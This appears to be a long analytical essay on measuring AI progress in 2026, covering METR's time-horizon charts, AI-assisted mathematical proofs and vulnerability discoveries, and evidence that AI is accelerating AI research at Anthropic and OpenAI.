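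METR agrees with much of this. It says its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It also thinks the times it reports for humans are probably too long, because its contractors started without the background knowledge an employee would have. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

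These objections weaken the case for the line's height more than for its slope. If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The 30% figure also comes from early 2025 models. The slope would mislead only if the tasks became less realistic as they got longer, or if models improved much more slowly on messy work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons there were sometimes much longer or shorter.

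In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the excitement over Mythos Preview by pointing out that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the chart covers only software tasks, and that the tests still had plenty of room at 80% or 95%. METR replies that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. That is a fair reason not to measure it, but it doesn't answer Marcus's point about high reliability.

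Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, rather than from larger models. If so, the chart is poor evidence for scaling, but it still shows that AI systems as a whole can do more, which is what matters in judging whether progress will plateau. He adds that Mythos Preview was close to trend on the ECI, a broader measure, so its leap on METR's chart may not mean that progress sped up.

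METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would not have merged about half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. If maintainers rejected half of all passing changes regardless of task length, even a model that passed every test would succeed only half the time, and its 50% horizon would fall to almost zero. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would, so the finding reflects their first drafts more than what they could eventually deliver.

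Results from real laboratory work are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the company's internal 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, by a factor of 33.

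### The disappointment over GPT-5

METR's figures from August 2025 showed an ordinary step forward with GPT-5 and did not support the talk of a plateau that followed its release. According to tdo, the 50% horizon rose from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released less than four months later, and the 80% horizon rose from 20 to 25 minutes. At that rate the 50% horizon would double in about 200 days, close to the long-run average but slower than the trend since 2023. On the larger task set METR introduced later, the same step corresponds to a doubling in about 137 days, almost exactly the recent trend.

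GPT-5's name probably encouraged people to expect more. GPT-4 had raised the horizon about eightfold over GPT-3.5, from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's, but users already had most of that gain from o1 and o3.

Some expert hopes were also too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs could bring a horizon of eight hours by then. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but that the extra spending had not produced a very large jump. The next leading models soon reached the eight-hour level. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, although the lower end of the interval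 was only five.

METR's data can't show that disappointed users were wrong about their own work. Someone who used GPT-5 to draft letters or plan lessons may have noticed no improvement over o3, and nobody had comparable data on such tasks.

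## New results in mathematics, security and algorithms

METR's time horizons became unreliable in 2026 because METR ran short of tasks that the best models failed. Discoveries avoid this problem because nobody has to write the question and its answer in advance. A model also cannot have memorised a proof that did not yet exist. But discoveries are hard to count, and companies announce their successes more readily than their failures.

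### METR's study of discovery rates

In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR looked for AI's effect on the overall rate of discovery. Its researchers gathered all the public records of discoveries they could find, plotted each over time, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. They counted every discovery, whoever made it, so they did not have to decide how much credit an AI system deserved. The method also includes the effect of people working faster with AI's help. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

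The sharpest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use. The table covers cURL and OpenSSL (two widely used networking programs), the Firefox browser, and Microsoft's products. The last column compares the 2026 count, scaled up to a full year, with the 2025 count.

| Software | 2025 | Part of 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
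| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws. AI was mentioned for only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927, so either most finders did not report using it or people were also looking harder. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones, though at cURL the number rated above low severity rose from 2 to 14. In the first half of 2026, reported vulnerabilities rose 45% on the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public, so the second figure may catch up.

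METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743 a month, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. People working with AI solved three problems from five existing lists of well-known problems in 2026. Two were on a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green, which mathematicians had been solving at just under two a year. METR called this weak evidence.

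A longer list collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or five to six a month. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, warns that these dates show when the website changed, and that some solutions were already years old. In METR's rough reconstruction, solutions came faster in 2024, for reasons it could not explain, and sped up again in 2026, when many came from AI.

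METR also followed seven records of optimisation, where people try to make a calculation faster or better:

- the time needed to train a small language model, nanoGPT
- the time needed to train an image classifier on a standard set of pictures, CIFAR-10
- the compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia
- the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems
- the best known solutions to a public library of such problems
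- the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware
- the theoretical cost of multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers

Progress had not clearly sped up in any of them. Stockfish, for example, had steadily gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. AI had set records in the two training contests, but the improvements were not unusually large. METR found the lack of a clear speed-up puzzling, since one team had reported in January that a simple model beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost.

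A computer can time a training run or score a chess match as easily as it can check a proof. The flat records in those areas therefore suggest that easy checking isn't enough for AI to improve rapidly, though it may be necessary.

METR offered four possible explanations for the uneven pattern. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on speeding up algorithms, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model use to find them. Models may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others, because of their training or the nature of the problems. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Poor records can also hide a real acceleration.

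Secrecy might explain the contests in training neural networks, but it is a poor explanation for Stockfish, whose developers publish their changes. Spending mattered in mathematics soon afterwards. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

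### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published more than 700 papers on 372 open problems, and one of METR's seven flat records improved immediately. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and the record is the lowest upper bound proved for ω. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the bound by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop 50 times as large, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Seven weeks later OpenAI published the exact value of ω, according to therandomarchivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*.

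Neither result makes computers faster yet, because the formula leaves out overheads that are enormous for tables of any practical size. Another result in the release is even less practical. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier since the 1960s. It replaces log n with roughly (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even without overheads, that would save less than one step in a trillion on billion-digit numbers. Such proofs don't change METR's other six records, which measure practical performance.

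The release also gives a rough success rate, which companies seldom provide. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's figures. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Of the 372, the model fully solved 63%, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, and solved special cases of another 27%. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Between 34% and 42% of the results came with a proof that a computer can check, depending on who counted.

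OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. A list of them would help people judge how much more progress to expect. If the failures resemble the successes, more computing power may solve many of them, but if they cluster in certain fields, they may mark a real limit.

### Counting the famous problems

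Companies choose which of their results to publish, so an outside list is a better guide. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked the status of each. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined. This count includes problems resolved by AI, by people with AI's help, and by people alone. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so the new annual rate is 16 times the previous record.

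The human baseline looks plausible. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, which would mean about 21 of 100 problems being solved between 1992 and 2025. That rate is an average of a third of a solution every six months.

Counting mentions favours old problems and those that many other results depend on. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. The recent results include major ones by this ranking too. Leech and colleagues report that the October release contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500.

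djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's release, they made up 21%.

A count of solved problems is much less useful when the problems aren't ranked. A website called Left to Solve reported 2,616 solutions within days of opening in late November. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, many were to minor questions about number sequences, and in some cases an agent had correctly proved a statement that someone had mistranslated from the original problem.

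A list of famous problems can also run out, as a benchmark can. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 problems would last about a year. If they are the hardest, they will be solved more slowly even while models improve, and in 2027 people could easily mistake that for a plateau. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt found it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year but expected it to.

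### The Jacobian counterexample

Numbers of solutions say little about originality. For that it helps to look at individual results, starting with one whose answer is short.

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) is a polynomial map, and (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. For this map it equals 1 everywhere. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map can be undone nearby, because no small region collapses.

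In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Most mathematicians who worked on the question tried to prove that the answer was yes, and several published incorrect proofs. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable found a map in three variables that meets Keller's condition but cannot be undone by a polynomial map. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but does not settle the case of two variables.

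Checking such an example takes only routine algebra. Over the complex numbers, any polynomial map of this kind that has no polynomial inverse sends two different points to the same place. A reader can therefore calculate one determinant and check that two such points give the same result.

Finding the example is far harder. Three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^80 possibilities. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote in a July post on the counterexample that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Something must have guided the search, but it isn't obvious what from the finished example. The result is strong evidence of problem-solving skill and much weaker evidence of new theory.

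### The Unique Games proof

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, part of the October release, is better evidence of new theory. The conjecture is about a kind of network colouring puzzle. Each point gets one of k colours, and each link has a rule that pairs up the colours, so the colour at one end allows only one colour at the other.

If a colouring exists that satisfies every rule, it's easy to find. The solver picks a colour for one point, follows the links to work out all the others, and starts again with another colour if that fails. This method stops working when even a few rules have to be broken. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where 99% of the rules can hold from one where no more than 1% can. He conjectured the same for percentages closer to 100 and 0. If a problem is NP-hard, a fast method for it would also solve a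 huge class of problems that have no known fast method.

If Khot's conjecture is true, many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard.

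Proofs in this area usually replace each colour with a long string of bits from an error-correcting code, then test the string by reading only a few bits. The test must tolerate a little noise but reject strings that are far from any valid one. Researchers had relied mainly on two constructions, the long code and the short code.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper the night it came out and sent her first impressions to her husband, Aaronson. She wrote that the proof, which uses neither of the usual codes, "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction. She found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant, and she still thought a more natural proof might exist.

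As recently as mid-2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* said that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had only applied known techniques. It is hard to say that of a construction that a leading specialist did not recognise. However, Moshkovitz's messages were a first reaction, and nobody had yet fully understood the proof. The construction would count as transformational creativity, in Boden's sense, only if the new code changes what others in the field can think of, and that will take time to find out.

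Some of the other October results look more like unexpected combinations of ideas. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. Boden had judged such combinations the hardest kind of creativity for computers.

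### The Riemann hypothesis and elliptic curves

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8, the first fixed limit below 1. Under that limit, the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10^24 could be wrong by roughly 10^21, compared with roughly 10^12 if the full hypothesis is true.

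Alpöge published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The main risk is that such a proof establishes a slightly different statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day. They used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They also ran the proof through several checkers written by different programmers, and certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

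Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. In a note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem they had already studied. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished Alpöge, who felt "far outpaced" near the end. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related version of the hypothesis. People had known about that argument for half a century without managing to carry it over.

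AI's contribution to recent work on elliptic curves was less original. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Drawing a line through two solutions in fractions usually produces a third. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions that generate infinitely many others in this way. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

Quanta Magazine's November 2026 article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The previous increase, from 28 to 29, had taken 18 years. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and finding a curve of higher rank does not show whether ranks have an upper limit. Answering that question seems to require an idea that AI had not supplied.

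Several other major questions are still open, including four that Yam News listed in late November: the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, part of the Yang–Mills problem in physics, and P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. OpenAI has published partial results on the first two. The Riemann hypothesis went from a partial result to a full proof in six weeks, so these may not stay open for long, but there is no reason to expect every partial result to lead to a full one.

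### What the Fields medallists object to

In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that mathematicians want understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for it. They warned that companies using open problems as benchmarks may close a line of research before it has produced new techniques and questions. By October, more than 8,000 colleagues had signed the paper, Hindustan Times reported.

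The Riemann proof is an obvious example of what worried them. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is to answer the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. This may be partly a problem of presentation, which can improve. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that other people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines or fewer.

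Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic published a 70-page article containing Claude's proof of Valiant's hypothesis, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* calls the article persuasive and quotes Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs another AI company, as saying that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude chose.

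The medallists' criticism raises a question about where new problems will come from, but it doesn't count against continued gains in solving them. People posed all the problems in djbinder's count, often after years of struggling with earlier ones. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), compares current practice to mining a non-renewable resource. He adds that even a rumour about a promising problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it, which gives researchers a reason to keep their ideas to themselves. How well AI systems can choose fruitful problems of their own is still largely untested.

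### Is mathematics a special case?

Most research is much harder to check than a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The surge in software vulnerabilities does little to settle whether skill in mathematics will extend to work that is harder to check, because a program can also check whether an attack works.

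Evidence from the rest of science is thin and already rather dated. In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economist James Brand analysed about 70,000 arXiv papers, along with twenty years of records about the others. In data up to early June, he found rapid growth in papers about AI but only a slight, recent acceleration in most other fields. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Proofs from 2025 had, if anything, slightly more errors than earlier ones. Some were simple algebra slips that a language model could have caught, so many authors were probably not using AI even to check their work. Brand's data predate the main wave of AI proofs, and counting papers would not measure an improvement in their quality.

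Brand suggests that the delay arises because researchers have limited time to understand what a model produces, the best models are expensive to run at length, and scientists in many fields have to test their ideas in the physical world. In physics, many theorists now use AI heavily, but Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even if a theory looked right on paper, physicists would need an experiment to decide between it and its rivals.

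The time experiments take limits how much a project can gain from faster thinking. If AI does everything except the experiments instantly, a project finishes twice as fast when experiments take up half of its time, but only 1.25 times as fast when they take up four fifths. The gain would be larger if AI also reduced the number of experiments researchers need.

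## AI speeding up AI research

AI research depends less than most sciences on slow physical experiments, because most of its experiments are training runs on computers. AI systems can therefore help with almost every step of building their successors. If each generation makes research faster, the speedup could more than offset the diminishing returns in the scaling laws. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

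In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI speeding up AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that the experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and that some saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Since then, OpenAI has published figures on its own research, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine its internal data.

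### A model of the loop

Economists who study research often use a formula like this one:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, for example how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. R is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, A's growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles.

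AI companies have so far offset this by adding researchers and computers. With these exponents, they must multiply their effort by about 1.8 each time A doubles to keep growth steady.

If AI does the research and R therefore rises in proportion to A, growth is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A makes growth about 7% faster if λ is 0.6 and about 7% slower if λ is 0.4.

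The growth rate changes slowly at first, taking ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement in software, to double in one case or halve in the other. But in the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so that A becomes infinite after about 15 times the length of the first doubling, so some limit outside the formula would have to stop it.

Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1, the dividing line. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) puts it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, has used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. These estimates are uncertain because research effort and software have mostly risen together, so it is hard to tell how much one depends on the other.

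Guesses about the size of the effect vary even more. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers that suggests progress could become two to 20 times as fast. Davidson thinks capabilities could increase a thousandfold within a year.

A measured speed-up is some evidence of a self-sustaining loop, but not enough on its own, because a temporary speed-up can also occur without one. If a company doubled R once and kept it there, growth would rise by half, but would return to its old rate by the time A had grown 2.3 times.

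### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-known measurement comes from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed the company's researchers. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that this amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Overall, METR also judged progress to be about twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It limited this judgement to well-defined tasks.

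Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and three unreleased models that finished training between July and October raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Anthropic was using more computing power each year, but it had done so before the speed-up too. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

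METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own use of AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with AI being a cause. Rodriguez also reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from end to end, under human supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year.

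In informal polls, staff gave a much higher estimate, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. If research effort had risen twelvefold, the formula with λ at 0.6 would make progress 4.4 times as fast, well above METR's range.

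The amount of code merged supports a smaller estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if coding is a third of the job and output is proportional to the product of the inputs, each raised to its share of the work, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes wordier programs, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Still, the estimate is close to the roughly 2.4-fold increase in research effort needed for a 1.7-fold speed-up when λ is 0.6.

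Ord raised the strongest objection to the benchmark figure. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, he estimated from the scores that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which the public could not see.

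That reply is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

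People can check some of this evidence with public data. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. However, Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with rivals' models than with its own past progress. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. It also noted that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

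The index could also understate progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests did not rise much faster even in the months when AI began to settle the most famous problems in the field.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could cause a plateau. It found no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would block further gains in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view had changed several times as it got more information.

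Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached this point. In its later filing for a stock market listing, it said it had, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without help. It reported that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks were real work at the company, so they include many of the complications that benchmarks leave out.

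The agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds broader categories, including 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

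The work that agents cannot do limits how much they can speed up AI research, as physical experiments do in other sciences. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's concern that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they become a larger share of researchers' work.

OpenAI's staff now use far more agent labour. In June, agents still worked fewer hours in total than people did. By the September report, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight hours of human work, and by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. The median researcher's daily use, at the prices customers pay, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Some of the extra output therefore comes from higher spending, which cannot keep quadrupling every two months or so for long.

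In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If that answer is accurate, six people with agents get at least as much done as ten without them, a productivity uplift of about 1.7 times. The survey has much the same weaknesses as Anthropic's polls, although people probably think harder when asked to choose a trade-off than when asked to estimate a multiplier.

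People still supply most of the important ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, says that researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers had developed some of their ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

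According to the same report, OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 ECI points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for the industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's pace is only 17% faster, a much smaller speed-up than Anthropic's. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI is compared with an industry trend that includes the same months. Still, if the pace had doubled at every leading company, the gap should have been larger.

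### Naam's case that forecasts overshoot

Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Many forecasts of rapid self-improvement rely on METR's time horizon. For the newest models, forecasters often estimate the time horizon from ECI scores, using the rule that it doubles with every five-point increase.

In September, Naam applied this rule and got 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research, had also projected about 11 hours for July 2026. But OpenAI's agents reached an 80% success rate only on research tasks of about 15 minutes, and even on shorter tasks they succeeded only 86% of the time.

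In November, Naam repeated the comparison with newer data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The projections in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times either figure. For the strongest model available from any company on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at 12 minutes. Naam concluded that the forecasts are too high and that the gap is widening.

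Naam lists three replies from critics in an addendum. One is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert into task lengths. The five-point rule comes from a period when both measures could still be checked against each other, and a figure like 26.7 hours depends on the rule holding well beyond that period. If the rule fails, the forecasts based on it are wrong, but METR's direct measurements are unaffected.

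Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used data from those two companies because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Such a lead could explain part of the difference between companies, but not the 33-fold gap between OpenAI's models and the extrapolations for those same models.

The third possible explanation is that an agent can't finish some tasks alone, perhaps because it lacks access to a system or the request was unclear. Even a small share of impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon surprisingly sharply. OpenAI's agents completed 86% of the shortest tasks, so at most 14% of those were impossible. If 14% of all tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 93% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, that would cut the 80% horizon from 3.1 hours to about 40 minutes, while the 50% horizon would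 fall only from 17.4 hours to about 11.6. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a fourfold or fivefold gap, but not a 33-fold gap unless they are more common among long tasks.

Much of the disagreement about speed also depends on which success rate people choose. A curve of METR's kind drawn through OpenAI's results for March and October gives roughly these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
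|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min |

This estimate is rough because it uses only two results for each month, and OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But it fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon has hardly changed. It also shows the 50% horizon doubling about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's own tasks. Agents are becoming able to do much longer research tasks some of the time, but they still fail short tasks almost as often as before.

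So Naam is right that the extrapolated horizons don't measure how long an agent can work reliably in a real laboratory. The evidence for slow progress is weaker. A company can also gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time, if checking its work takes much less time than doing it.

METR found a research speedup at Anthropic that, according to Rodriguez, *AI 2027* had forecast for early 2027. By this measure, Anthropic is a few months ahead of the scenario, even though OpenAI's and Google's agents are far behind it on the length of tasks they can complete reliably.

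### Choosing which experiments to run

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. But research also involves deciding which experiments are worth doing, which CORE-Bench doesn't test.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and according to Help Net Security they rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026. A direct comparison with people would give people and agents the same research tasks and have them design the experiments and draw the conclusions, while one coding agent ran all the experiments. This would separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

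Even such a test could miss part of what OpenAI's researchers think people do better. On a benchmark task, somebody has already decided what to improve and how to measure it. A researcher at a company also has to choose among many possible projects, and may not find out for months whether the choice was good.

Another way to compare agents with people is by how much each gains from a larger budget of money or time. Agents are cheap and quick, so they often lead when the budget is small. In RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. People were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored about twice as high as the agents with 32. Those agents are now very old, but an automated researcher would have to overcome people's advantage in using extra time.

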